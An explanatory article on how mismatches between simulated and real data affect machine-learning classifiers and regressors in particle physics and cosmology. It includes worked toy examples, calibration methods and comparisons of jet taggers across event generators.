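# Mismatch between simulation and real data in learned models for science

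## Why scientific models are trained on simulations

Simulation-to-data mismatch is any difference between the distributions of simulated and real events. It becomes a problem when researchers train a machine-learning model on simulated measurements and then apply it to real ones. The model may be a classifier, which sorts events into kinds, or a regressor, which estimates a quantity such as an energy. Researchers train on simulations because they know the correct answers only for simulated events. Where the simulation is wrong, the model can learn features that are absent from real data, and testing it on more simulated events will not reveal this.

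Most of the evidence on this problem comes from particle physics, but training models on simulations is common in other fields too. Cosmologists simulate universes with different amounts of matter and train networks to estimate those amounts from maps of galaxies. Cosmic-ray observatories simulate the shower of particles that one incoming nucleus sets off in the atmosphere, and neutrino telescopes simulate faint flashes of light in ice or water. In gamma spectroscopy, which identifies radioactive materials by the gamma rays they emit, researchers simulate the spectrum that a detector would record. *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) also names the interiors of neutron stars and the signals of gravitational-wave detectors as subjects that suit networks trained on simulators.

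### From a collision to a measured number

ATLAS is one of the large detectors at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the proton collider at CERN, near Geneva. Physicists there may want to know how often collisions produce a Higgs boson that decays into two tau leptons, which are heavy, short-lived relatives of the electron. *FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition* (Benato, Bhimji and colleagues, 2024) presents a public simulated data set built around this measurement. In its setting, two weeks of running the collider yield about 1,015 of these Higgs events and roughly 1,050,000 background events, which leave similar traces without a Higgs boson. About 95% of the background comes from decays of the Z boson.

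*The Monte Carlo Ecosystem in High-Energy Physics* (van Beekveld, Bothmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how programs called event generators simulate proton collisions, starting from theory. The generator picks one constituent, a quark or a gluon, from each proton, using distributions that physicists have fitted to earlier measurements. It calculates how probable each outcome of their collision is and draws one at random, which gives an event with a few particles. Quarks and gluons then radiate more quarks and gluons. Nobody can calculate this cascade exactly, so the generator approximates it as a random sequence of single splittings, called the parton shower. Next, the quarks and gluons bind into composite particles called hadrons. Physicists cannot yet derive this step from first principles either, so generators use models with free parameters, which physicists tune until the output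 resembles measured data.

The software framework Geant4 then simulates the particles' passage through the detector. It tracks each one through the magnetic field and the material and records where it deposits energy. Digitisation converts the deposits into electronic signals, including the effects of noise and thresholds, and usually adds the signals of other proton collisions that happen at almost the same moment. *Modern Machine Learning and Particle Physics* (Schwartz, 2021) estimates that an event has about ten dimensions after the first calculation, a thousand when the stable particles emerge, and a hundred million in the detector's readout channels.

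From here on, physicists run simulated and real events through the same reconstruction software so that the two are comparable. The software turns electronic signals into tracks, electrons, muons and jets (a jet is the spray of particles that one energetic quark or gluon produces). In the data set of Benato and colleagues, 28 numbers describe each event, including the momentum of an electron or muon, the momentum of the hadrons from a tau decay, and the momentum that escaping neutrinos seem to have carried off. A classifier reduces the 28 numbers to one score, which is close to 1 for events that resemble the simulated Higgs events and close to 0 for events that resemble the simulated background.

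The simplest way to get from scores to a measurement is a cut. Physicists keep the events above some threshold and count them. If $N$ is the observed count, and $S$ and $B$ are the counts of signal and background that the simulation predicts above the cut, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{N - B}{S}.$$

This number is the signal strength, the measured rate divided by the rate predicted by the Standard Model, the established theory of particles, so a value of 1 means agreement. *Study of tt̄H and tH production in the H→ττ channel* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2026) reported 1.51 for Higgs bosons produced together with a pair of top quarks, with an uncertainty of about 0.7 upwards and 0.6 downwards. Many analyses use the whole histogram of scores instead of a single cut. They predict $\mu S_i + B_i$ events in each bin $i$ and find the $\mu$ that best fits all the bins. *Search for Higgs bosons produced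 in association with a high-energy photon* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) fitted the output of a neural network in this way and obtained a signal strength of 0.2.

Such a measurement uses simulation twice, to train the classifier and to predict the counts. The second use is more dangerous, because wrong predicted counts bias the result. *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* explains that in a histogram analysis, a badly trained classifier makes the result less precise but does not bias it. In an invented case with $S = 100$, $B = 400$ and $N = 480$, the signal strength is 0.8. If the true background above the cut is 420, 5% more than predicted, the correct answer is 0.6. Without any cut, the measurement would be hopeless, because in the tau example an error of one part in a thousand in the background is about 1,050 events, slightly more than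 the entire Higgs signal.

### Why real events carry no labels

Physicists can't label a collision by looking at it, as a person can label a photograph of a cat, and for the Higgs boson the obstacle is partly one of principle. Schwartz points out that quantum mechanics assigns one amplitude, $\mathcal{M}_S$, to producing a given set of particles through a Higgs boson and another, $\mathcal{M}_B$, to producing the same particles without one. The probability of the outcome is proportional to $|\mathcal{M}_S + \mathcal{M}_B|^2$, which includes cross terms that belong to neither process alone, so there is no answer to whether a particular event contained a Higgs boson.

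Often one amplitude is much larger than the other, so physicists can neglect the cross terms. They then treat the data as a mixture, $p_{\text{data}}(x) = \alpha_S\, p_S(x) + \alpha_B\, p_B(x)$, and try to measure the fraction $\alpha_S$. The events still have no labels, because where the two densities overlap, a recorded event $x$ could have come from either one.

In other tasks, each example has a correct label, but nobody can observe it directly in real data. A standard example is b-tagging, which identifies jets that contain a hadron with a bottom quark (b-jets). Such a hadron typically travels a few millimetres to centimetres before it decays, and physicists have to infer its presence from the tracks of its decay products. In a simulated event, they can look it up in the generator's record. *Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events* (ATLAS Collaboration,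 2026) labels a simulated jet as a b-jet if the record contains a b-hadron above a minimum momentum within a narrow cone around the jet's axis. If there is none, the procedure checks for a hadron with a charm quark, then for a tau lepton, and labels any remaining jet a light jet. ATLAS trained GN2, its current tagging network, on labels taken from simulation.

### What the score estimates

Write $x$ for the features of an event and $y$ for its label, 1 for signal and 0 for background. Training a classifier usually means choosing the function $s(x)$ that minimises the binary cross-entropy, the average over the training events of

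$$-\,y \log s(x) - (1-y)\log\bigl(1-s(x)\bigr).$$

If signal and background carry equal total weight, the events at one particular $x$ contribute an amount proportional to $-p(x|1)\log s - p(x|0)\log(1-s)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives $p(x|1)/s = p(x|0)/(1-s)$, and therefore

$$\frac{s(x)}{1-s(x)} = \frac{p(x|1)}{p(x|0)} = r(x).$$

So a score of 0.8 means that events with these features are four times as dense among the signal as among the background. No other quantity distinguishes two fully specified hypotheses better than this density ratio (the Neyman–Pearson lemma). When the training classes are unequal in size, the right-hand side is multiplied by the constant $p(y{=}1)/p(y{=}0)$ (Dorigo and de Castro Manzano, 2020, *Dealing with Nuisance Parameters using Machine Learning in High Energy Physics*). The equality is exact only for an ideal classifier, but a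 flexible network with enough training events comes close.

Both densities in the ratio describe simulated events. More training events and a better network bring $s/(1-s)$ closer to $p_{\text{sim}}(x|1)/p_{\text{sim}}(x|0)$, which may differ from the ratio in real data. Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017) warned in *Classification without labels* that a model trained this way risks learning artifacts of the simulation. The ATLAS Collaboration (2025) found in *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* that the inputs to its taggers are distributed and correlated differently in collision data and in simulation, and judged that correcting each variable separately was impractical.

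### Nuisance parameters and systematic uncertainty

Physicists represent much of what they do not know about a simulation with nuisance parameters, which are uncertain quantities that affect the data but are not what the experiment aims to measure. One example in the data set of Benato and colleagues is the tau energy scale, a factor that multiplies the measured momentum of the hadrons from a tau decay. Its best estimate is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Whether a quantity is a nuisance parameter depends on what the experiment measures. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) gives the example of the Higgs boson's mass, which is a nuisance parameter when physicists measure how strongly the boson couples to other particles, but not when they measure the mass itself.

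If the simulation has a nuisance parameter $\theta$, the density ratio becomes $r(x;\theta)$, and the best classifier for one value of $\theta$ may not be the best for the true value. Dorigo and de Castro Manzano use a toy model to illustrate how a nuisance parameter affects a cut on the classifier score. The density of scores is $e^{x}/(e-1)$ for signal and $\alpha e^{-\alpha x}/(1-e^{-\alpha})$ for background, where $x$ is now the score and $\alpha$ is the nuisance parameter. A cut at 0.5 keeps 62% of the signal whatever $\alpha$ is, but it keeps 38% of the background if $\alpha = 1$, 32% if $\alpha = 1.5$ and 27% if $\alpha = 2$. Someone who assumes $\alpha = 1.5$ when the true value is 1 will underestimate the background and report too much signal.

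Systematic uncertainty is the part of a result's uncertainty that comes from imperfect knowledge of the experiment or the theory. Recording more events does not by itself reduce it. Statistical uncertainty falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so four times as many collisions halve it, but a 1% uncertainty in an energy scale remains 1% until physicists calibrate the detector better. Larger samples also allow better calibrations, and *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) notes that systematic uncertainties usually do shrink as data accumulate, only more slowly. Physicists commonly estimate systematic uncertainties by shifting the simulation's parameters and repeating the analysis.

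Some flaws in a simulation are not described by any of its parameters. The standard statistical methods for tuning a generator assume that some setting of its parameters is the true one, which van Beekveld and colleagues consider almost certainly false. Benato and colleagues similarly acknowledge that six nuisance parameters exactly describe every distortion in their benchmark, and that it therefore does not test defences against unanticipated errors.

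### Control regions and scale factors

Real data can check a simulation even without labels on single events. A control region is a selection of real events whose composition is well known and which physicists use for checks and corrections. In a search for Higgs bosons decaying to taus, for example, a region that consists mostly of Z bosons decaying to taus can serve, because it involves the same particles in the detector. A scale factor is the ratio of an efficiency measured in real data to the same efficiency in simulation,

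$$\text{SF} = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{data}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}}.$$

If 70% of simulated b-jets pass a cut and 66% of real ones do, the scale factor is about 0.94 (66/70), and physicists multiply the weights of the simulated b-jets that pass by 0.94.

*Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events* shows how this works for GN2. ATLAS selected events with one electron, one muon of opposite charge and two jets. Most such events come from pairs of top quarks, each of which decays into a bottom quark and a W boson. ATLAS then paired each jet with one of these leptons and calculated the mass of each pair. When a jet and a lepton come from the same top quark, that mass rarely exceeds about 150 GeV (a proton's mass is about 1 GeV). The signal region therefore contains events with both masses below 175 GeV, and in the simulation both jets are b-jets in about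 58% of them. Three control regions, where one or both masses are higher, contain more jets that are not b-jets. A single fit to all four regions adjusts the mix of jet flavours and the tagging efficiency together.

The scale factors for b-jets ranged from 0.9 to 1.3, depending on the jet's momentum and score range. For light jets that the network mistakes for b-jets, a separate calibration gave factors of 1.3 to 1.5 in most score ranges. Errors of this size are not unique to the new network. *A continuous calibration of the ATLAS flavour-tagging classifiers via optimal transportation maps* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) gives typical corrections for the LHC's previous running period of less than 5% for b-jets, but up to 20% for charm jets and 50% for light jets. The simulation therefore predicts fairly well how often the tagger identifies b-jets, but is much less accurate for the rate of rare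 mistakes.

### Conditional shift and label shift

In the vocabulary of machine learning, the labelled data a model is trained on form the source domain, here the simulation, and the data it is applied to form the target domain, here the real events. The joint distribution of features and labels factorises as

$$p(x,y) = p(x|y)\,p(y),$$

and either factor can differ between the domains. Label shift is a change in $p(y)$, in how often each true answer occurs. Conditional shift is a change in $p(x|y)$, in how the data look for a given true answer. *ELSA* (2023) illustrates the former with a disease that is more common in one region than in another but produces the same symptoms in both. If a second clinic used a badly calibrated thermometer, that would be conditional shift.

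The two do different damage to a classifier. The odds that an event is signal are

$$\frac{p(1|x)}{p(0|x)} = r(x)\,\frac{p(1)}{p(0)}.$$

Label shift alone changes only the constant factor at the end, so the classifier still ranks events in the right order, and anyone who knows the new proportions can correct the odds. Conditional shift changes $r(x)$ itself, so the ranking may also be wrong. In the tau data set, a change in the overall background level is label shift, while a wrong energy scale mainly causes conditional shift.

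Whether an error counts as label shift or conditional shift depends on how the classes are defined. The background in that example is a mixture of events with a single Z boson, with a pair of top quarks, and with a pair of W or Z bosons. If the simulation has too few top-quark events, that is label shift for a classifier with four classes, one for signal and one for each type of background. If the classifier has only two classes, signal and background, the same error changes the shape of $p(x|\text{background})$ and counts as conditional shift.

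Conditional shift is also the harder of the two to diagnose, because unlabelled target data show only the total density $p(x)$, which many combinations of $p(x|y)$ and $p(y)$ can produce. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) states that, without further constraints, labelled source data and unlabelled target data do not in general determine the target's $p(x|y)$. Methods that train on unlabelled real events, as the CMS experiment did for its tau classifier, therefore need an additional constraint. In the ATLAS b-jet measurement, it comes from the jet–lepton masses, which carry information about the flavours of the jets without using the tagger's score. The fit could therefore correct the flavour mix, by factors of roughly 0.7 to 1.3, separately from the tagger's response to a true b-jet.

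## How a network comes to rely on what the simulation gets wrong

Training adjusts a network to lower its loss. Any feature that separates the classes in the simulation helps do this, whether the separation comes from nature or from an approximation in the simulation program.

In an extreme case, LHCb, another experiment at the LHC, ran a contest in 2015 in which participants had to separate a hypothetical decay of the tau lepton into three muons from background events. The training data combined simulated signal with real background. As Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin explain in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), a classifier could reach a high score by using features that the simulation describes badly. It would then be separating simulated events from real ones instead of identifying the decay.

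Most classifiers train on simulated events of both classes, which removes this shortcut but leaves a subtler one. A simulation error can still help a network separate the classes if it affects mainly one of them. *Performance versus Resilience in Modern Quark-Gluon Tagging* (Butter, Dillon and colleagues, 2022) compares jets from three event generators, Pythia, Herwig and Sherpa. The number of particles in a quark jet is nearly the same in all three, but the number in a gluon jet varies between them. A network that trains on one generator will learn the difference between quark and gluon jets as that generator simulates it.

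A network's output does not show whether the network relies on errors in the simulation. *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics* (Kharuk, 2026), which uses a toy air-shower detector, states that more powerful networks are more fragile because they respond to smaller differences between the training data and the real data.

### A constructed example with two features

The following case is invented, but it shows how much a wrong feature can cost. Each event has two independent, normally distributed features with unit variance, and signal and background are equally common. The first feature has mean $+1$ for signal and $-1$ for background, in simulation and in reality. The second has means $+a$ and $-a$ in simulation but $+b$ and $-b$ in real data. In simulation, the logarithm of the density ratio is

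$$\log r(x) = 2x_1 + 2a\,x_2,$$

so the ideal classifier calls an event signal if $x_1 + a x_2 > 0$. The weight on the second feature depends only on $a$, since the training data contain no information about $b$. For a real signal event, the sum $x_1 + a x_2$ has mean $1+ab$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{1+a^2}$. The accuracy on real data is therefore

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+ab}{\sqrt{1+a^2}}\right),$$

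where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

With $a=2$, the classifier is right for 98.7% of simulated events. On real data, its accuracy is 91.0% if the second feature is half as informative as in the simulation ($b=1$) and 67.3% if it carries no information ($b=0$). A classifier that uses only the first feature gets 84.1% in every case, so using the second feature still helps when $b=1$ but is much worse than ignoring it when $b=0$.

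The break-even point is where the accuracy equals $\Phi(1)$, which gives

$$b = \frac{\sqrt{1+a^2}-1}{a} \approx 0.62.$$

The feature can thus lose more than two thirds of its simulated separation before it does net harm. If $b$ is below $-0.5$, meaning the simulation has the effect's direction wrong, the classifier does worse than random guessing. A test on fresh simulated events would give 98.7% accuracy in all these cases.

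### A weaker classifier and a wrong result

Wrong predicted counts make a measurement wrong, but lower network accuracy alone does not. Nachman (2019), in *A guide for deploying Deep Learning in LHC searches*, explains that a trained network is a fixed function of its inputs, just as the mass of a jet is, and physicists can use any fixed function if they know how often signal and background pass a cut on it. The same simulation is often used to train the network and predict the counts, so a single error in the simulation can both lower the network's accuracy and make the predicted counts wrong.

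The two-feature example shows how different the sizes can be. Suppose that $b=1$ and that the real data contain 1,000 signal events and 10,000 background events. About 910 signal and 899 background events pass the classifier's cut, 1,809 in total. The simulation predicts 987 and 127. The estimated signal strength is then

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1809-127}{987} \approx 1.70,$$

although the correct value is 1. If physicists instead measure both efficiencies in control regions, they recover the correct value, with a statistical uncertainty of 4.7%. A classifier trained on a perfect simulation would have achieved 4.5% with the same kind of cut. In this example, the wrong weight inside the network costs very little precision, and almost all the damage comes from the wrong efficiencies.

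The comparison by Butter and colleagues allows a similar separation for a realistic network. They trained a version of ParticleNet, which processes a jet as a set of neighbouring particles, to distinguish quark jets from gluon jets. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen quark jet scores higher than a randomly chosen gluon jet.

| Tested on | Trained on Pythia | Trained on Sherpa | Trained on Herwig |
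|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.886 |
| Sherpa | 0.856 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Herwig | 0.804 | 0.820 | 0.833 |

The score of the network trained on Pythia drops from 0.900 to 0.804 on Herwig jets. Training on Herwig instead recovers only 0.029 of this 0.096 loss. The rest arises because Herwig's quark and gluon jets are more alike than Pythia's, so even a network trained on them separates them less well. If real jets looked like Herwig's, most of the loss would occur because the expected performance was too optimistic, and a smaller part because the network was trained on Pythia.

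Nachman's reassurance does not hold when the result is calculated directly from the network's numerical output. Gambhir, LeBlanc and Zhou (2025), in *The Pareto frontier of resilient jet tagging*, trained a network on Pythia jets, converted its scores into density ratios, and used these to estimate the fraction of quark jets in a mixture. The true fraction was 0.50, and the average estimate was 0.490 for Pythia jets but 0.296 for Herwig jets. Because the estimate is calculated from the simulated density ratio, an error in the ratio becomes an error in the estimate. The same holds for a regressor that outputs the quantity of interest, such as the energy of a cosmic ray or the amount of matter in the universe.

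### Errors that single histograms do not show

Comparing the histogram of each input in simulated and real events can reveal errors in individual inputs, but not in how the inputs vary together. *A Convolutional Neural Network based Cascade Reconstruction for the IceCube Neutrino Observatory* (2021), a paper on a neutrino telescope in the Antarctic ice, constructs an example by adding pairs of artificial variables with covariance $+c$ in real events and $-c$ in simulated events. Each variable on its own has the same distribution in both samples.

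The two variables together reveal the difference. If each has unit variance and $c = 0.5$, they have the same sign in two thirds of the real events but only one third of the simulated ones. Anyone who guesses "real" when the signs agree will be right two times out of three, even though every one-dimensional histogram matches. A neural network combines its inputs freely, so it can easily learn such a pattern and use it to separate signal from background.

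The IceCube team therefore trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to distinguish real events from simulated ones. If the simulation were perfect, the forest could do no better than guess. They applied this test to the quantities their network reconstructs, separately for each reconstruction method and in combination.

LHCb's contest checked the classifier's output instead. According to Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin, the organisers supplied real and simulated events from a control channel, a well-known decay with a similar arrangement of particles to the signal. They computed the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the score in the two samples and rejected any classifier whose gap reached 0.09. In the two-feature example with $b=1$, the gap for signal events would be about 0.35. Because the score combines all the inputs, this check can detect errors in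 their correlations if those errors change the score. However, the control channel only resembles the signal, and the simulation may be better for one than for the other.

Estimating the uncertainty is hard for the same reason as finding the error. Nachman notes that for a network with many inputs, physicists need the full covariance of the inputs' uncertainties, which they often do not know and which would be impractically large anyway. For the parton shower and hadronisation, they commonly estimate the uncertainty by comparing two generators, so a single comparison has to cover many separate physical effects.

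### A network trained on one simulated universe and tested on others

Cosmology offers a clean test of a network that outputs the measured quantity itself. N-body codes all simulate how dark matter clusters under gravity, but they use different numerical methods. In *Field-Level Comparison and Robustness Analysis of Cosmological N-Body Simulations*, Bayer, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2025) trained an image-recognition network on maps from 1,000 runs of the code Gadget. Each run followed $256^3$ particles in a cube roughly 120 million light-years across. The network estimated $\Omega_m$, which gives the density of matter in the universe, and $\sigma_8$, which describes how strongly matter clumps.

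They then tested the network on about 50 runs each from four other N-body codes and from IllustrisTNG, a hydrodynamic simulation in the CAMELS suite that also includes gas, supernovae and black holes. The usual summary statistic is the power spectrum, which measures how much the density varies on each length scale. In a run with identical starting conditions and parameters, the N-body codes' power spectra agreed to within a few percent. Yet on maps from the code Ramses, the network consistently overestimated $\Omega_m$ and underestimated $\sigma_8$, with errors above 20% for both. On IllustrisTNG, it also misjudged $\sigma_8$ but got $\Omega_m$ right in many runs. Leaving gas and supernovae out of the training simulations therefore did no more harm than switching to a different method of computing gravity.

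Bayer and colleagues traced the problem to resolution. Ramses refines its grid only where matter is dense, so the near-empty regions between galaxies come out smooth. Gadget uses a fixed resolution and forms small clumps in these regions, which may not be physical. The network seems to have used such small-scale structure to estimate the parameters. Two other tests support this. Enzo, which also has an adaptive grid, produced errors in the same directions as Ramses. When the team ran the N-body codes, including Gadget, at twice the resolution, the network's estimates were significantly biased in every case.

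But unfamiliar maps did not always lead to wrong answers. The team used a statistical test, PQMass, that divides the space of possible maps into regions and compares how many maps from each code fall into each region. If two codes produced the same distribution, the test statistic would average 49, with a standard deviation of about 10. When compared with Gadget, the statistic averaged about 77 for Ramses and IllustrisTNG and about 64 for Abacus, CUBEP³M and PKDGrav3. Maps from the latter three codes therefore also differed detectably from the training data, but the network's estimates for them were almost unbiased.

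CUBEP³M is the most striking of the three because, in the run with matched starting conditions, its map correlated less well with Gadget's than any other code's did. This is probably because it forms the same structures in slightly different places, which hardly matters to a network that estimates properties of the whole universe. Similarly, in the two-feature example, an error in a feature that the classifier gives no weight would do no harm. A test that distinguishes simulated from real data can therefore raise a false alarm, although in this comparison the two simulations with the highest values also gave the most biased estimates.

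### Why dropping suspect variables is costly

One possible remedy is to remove the features that the simulation describes badly. Bayer and colleagues did this by blurring the maps before training and testing. Blurring over about six grid spacings removed the bias for both Ramses and high-resolution Gadget, and brought all the simulations into agreement under PQMass. But the error bars widened, because the blurring also removed real information about the two parameters.

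The number of particles in a jet is the most powerful single variable that Butter and colleagues examined for telling quark jets from gluon jets, and it is also the one on which the generators differ most. Gluon jets contain more particles because a gluon radiates more than a quark, in a ratio of 9 to 4 for the basic emission. In gluon jets, the distribution peaks at about 40 particles in Herwig and at 45 to 50 in Pythia. Removing this variable would avoid that disagreement but make the jets harder to tell apart. *Quarks and gluons in the Lund plane* (2021) applies a cut that removes splittings with low relative transverse momentum inside a jet. As the cut became stricter, the taggers became less sensitive to the choice of simulation but also less able to separate quarks from gluons.

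A calculation by Nachman indicates when an uncertain feature is still worth using. Suppose that it is independent of the other features, that the signal is small compared with the background, and that only the background efficiency is uncertain. An extra cut on the feature keeps a fraction $\varepsilon_S$ of the signal and $\varepsilon_B$ of the background. If $B'$ background events remain and $r$ is the relative uncertainty on $\varepsilon_B$, his comparison implies that the cut multiplies the significance of the signal by

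$$\frac{\varepsilon_S}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_B}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2B'}}.$$

A cut that keeps half the signal and a tenth of the background, with a 10% uncertainty on the background it keeps, improves a search as long as fewer than 150 background events remain. If physicists reduce the uncertainty to 1%, the limit rises to 15,000. An imperfectly simulated feature is therefore often worth keeping in a search with few events, but it can do harm in a large sample unless physicists calibrate it well. They can also keep the feature and train the network partly on real data, as CMS did with unlabelled events for its tau classifier.

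### Accuracy and modelling uncertainty in jet taggers

Larger networks that work directly on the particles in a jet extract more information than older ones that use a few calculated quantities. *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024) examined whether the larger networks also depend more on the simulation. Six networks learned to recognise jets from fast-moving top quarks among jets from light quarks and gluons. The table shows each network's background rejection when it keeps half of the top jets. A rejection of 100 means one background jet in 100 passes.

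| Network | Input | Background rejection |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet 50 | The jet as a 64 × 64 image | 18 |
| EFN | Particles, weighted by momentum | 24 |
| hlDNN | 15 calculated quantities | 47 |
| DNN | A list of up to 80 particles | 73 |
| PFN | An unordered set of particles | 93 |
| ParticleNet | Particles and their neighbours | 156 |

ATLAS estimated the uncertainties by varying the simulated jets while leaving each trained network unchanged. For top jets, it compared Pythia with Herwig. For background jets, it compared two shower models in Herwig and two hadronisation models in Sherpa. It also shifted the particles' measured momenta and positions within the known accuracy of the detector, and changed some arbitrary scales in the theoretical calculation.

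Among the five networks that use individual particles or images of them, those with higher rejection generally had larger uncertainties. ResNet 50 was the exception, with a large uncertainty and the worst performance. For all the networks, theoretical uncertainties were larger than detector uncertainties, and the parton shower and hadronisation contributed most over most of the momentum range. Five networks are a small sample, and ATLAS describes its procedure as too approximate for a real analysis. In one check against real collisions, however, the estimated uncertainty for the hlDNN covered the measured difference between data and simulation at every momentum.

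The EFN, which by design gives little weight to low-momentum particles, was much less sensitive than ParticleNet to the choice of shower and hadronisation model. But its rejection was only about a quarter of that of the PFN, which has a similar structure without this restriction. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a thesis that revisits the study, concludes that the low-momentum particles must carry much of the information that separates top jets from the background. Physicists depend on the generators' models for the details of these particles.

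Gambhir and colleagues found the same trade-off with many more networks, though without simulating a detector. They trained networks of different types and sizes on Pythia jets and measured how much the AUC changed on Herwig jets. The most complex type, a transformer, reached a high AUC but was among the most sensitive to the generator. For top jets, some networks with almost the same AUC differed widely in sensitivity, so extra complexity sometimes increased dependence on the simulation without improving performance. The team also trained small networks to imitate a large one. Many of the small networks improved, but none beat the best existing combinations of accuracy and robustness.

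The effect can be large in other taggers. *Classifying hadronic objects in ATLAS with ML/AI algorithms* (2026) reports that the performance of networks for identifying W bosons falls by up to 40% when the parton-shower model changes. *A compact, interrogable Tree Tensor Network Jet Tagger on Lund declustering trees* (2026) describes the loss as generally larger for more expressive models. But in *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties*, Ghosh and Nachman (2021) found that background rejection differed by about 40% between Pythia and Herwig even for a small network, which used seven calculated quantities and two layers of 50 nodes to identify W bosons.

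These comparisons between generators are only a substitute for comparing them with real jets, which might lie outside the range the generators span. *Performance and efficiency of a transformer-based quark/gluon jet tagger* (2025) cites measurements of a quantity related to the number of particles in a jet, in which various generators differed from ATLAS data by more than 50%. A disagreement this large makes it plausible that the parton shower is also the largest theoretical uncertainty in that tagger's calibration.

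The more accurate tagger can still be the better choice. If ParticleNet lost 40% of its background rejection on real jets, its rejection would still be about twice that of the hlDNN in simulation. Physicists lose part of the expected gain and some confidence in the predicted efficiencies. Scale factors can correct the predictions, but they do not restore the lost rejection, and ATLAS expects their uncertainties to be larger for the more sensitive taggers. Physicists cannot measure scale factors directly for jets from hypothetical particles, because no real sample of those jets exists.

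When a network's output feeds directly into the result, robustness can matter more than accuracy. Gambhir and colleagues repeated their estimate of the quark fraction with a smaller network, and corrected both networks' results by reweighting the jets of one generator to resemble those of the other. For a true fraction of 0.25, the large network then gave 0.305 ± 0.006 and the small one 0.268 ± 0.013, so the less accurate classifier came closer. For a true fraction of 0.50, the results were 0.529 ± 0.006 and 0.478 ± 0.017. Gambhir and colleagues count only the small network as unbiased in both cases, but at 0.50 the two errors are of similar size, and the small network counts as unbiased mainly because its uncertainty is almost three times as large.

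## Sweeping the simulation's parameters, and what it costs

When physicists vary a simulation to estimate a systematic uncertainty, each data set made with a particular choice of parameters or a particular program is called a simulation variant. Physicists can then evaluate one trained classifier on every variant, mix the variants into one training set, or train a new classifier for each variant.

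### Evaluating one classifier on every variant

Ghosh, Nachman and Whiteson (2021), in *Uncertainty Aware Learning for High Energy Physics*, describe the routine at the LHC. Physicists train the classifier on events simulated with the best estimate $\theta_0$ of the nuisance parameter. They then run the events of each variant through the unchanged network and fill a histogram of the scores. This gives the predicted signal and background counts in each bin, $S_j(\theta)$ and $B_j(\theta)$, for several values of $\theta$. The fit to the observed counts $N_j$ minimises

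$$\sum_j \Bigl[\mu S_j(\theta) + B_j(\theta) - N_j \log\bigl(\mu S_j(\theta) + B_j(\theta)\bigr)\Bigr] + \frac{(\theta-\theta_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The sum is smallest when the predicted counts match the observed ones, and the last term penalises values of $\theta$ far from $\theta_0$, whose uncertainty is $\sigma$. Because the fit can adjust $\theta$ as well as the signal strength $\mu$, more values of $\mu$ are compatible with the data, so the uncertainty on $\mu$ grows.

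In the earlier example with two features, the estimated signal strength was 1.70 instead of 1. If physicists evaluate the same classifier on a variant with $b=1$, they get exactly 1, and the 0.70 gap between the two estimates shows how uncertain the result is.

This procedure protects the measurement against wrong predicted counts, as long as the real data resemble one of the variants or something between them. It does not improve the classifier. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example in which signal events cluster around the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ and background events around the opposite point. A classifier trained at $\theta=\pi/4$ has an AUC of 0.978 on events with that value, but only 0.924 on events with $\theta=\pi/2$, where a classifier suited to that value would reach 0.978.

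### Training on a mixture of variants

Physicists can instead train one network on events from all the variants together, without telling it which event came from which variant. Let $w_k$ be the share of training events from variant $k$, and $p_k$ the densities in that variant. With signal and background equally weighted, the ideal network learns

$$\frac{s(x)}{1-s(x)} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, p_k(x|1)}{\sum_k w_k\, p_k(x|0)} = \sum_k c_k(x)\, r_k(x), \qquad c_k(x) = \frac{w_k\,p_k(x|0)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(x|0)}.$$

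The first equality is equivalent to Ghosh and colleagues' formula for the score, and rearranging it gives the second. The network learns an average of the individual variants' density ratios $r_k$, weighted by $c_k(x)$, the probability that a background event with features $x$ came from variant $k$. This average need not be the best response for any single variant.

The two-feature example shows how this can reduce accuracy. Suppose that half the training events come from a variant in which the second feature has strength 2 and half from one in which it carries no information. The table gives the percentage of real events each classifier gets right.

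| True strength $b$ | Trained on strength 2 only | Trained on the mixture | Trained on the true strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7 | 96.0 | 98.7 |
| 1 | 91.0 | 90.5 | 92.1 |
| 0 | 67.3 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| −1 | 32.7 | 67.8 | 92.1 |

Mixing the variants lowers accuracy by 2.7 percentage points if the original simulation was right and raises it by 14.7 if the second feature turns out to be useless. If the true value is halfway between the variants, mixing makes almost no difference. If it is outside them, at −1, the mixed classifier does much better than the original one but still worse than a classifier that ignores the second feature, which gets 84.1% right.

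Training on a range of parameter values sometimes brings no gain. Ghosh and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on a mixture of 21 values of $\theta$, evenly spaced between 0 and $\pi/2$. By symmetry, it weights both features equally, as does a classifier trained only at $\pi/4$, so the two rank events in the same order.

Physicists also have to choose the shares $w_k$, and a different choice gives a different network. They still have to evaluate the mixed network on each variant separately, because it accepts different fractions of signal and background in each one, and they need those fractions to predict the counts.

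### Training a new classifier for each variant

Retraining gives the best classifier for each setting, and comparing it with the original shows how much a wrong training set reduces accuracy. Butter and colleagues made this comparison by training their jet tagger on each generator in turn. But retraining cannot show which variant resembles the real data, so it helps most when an experiment can measure the true setting another way.

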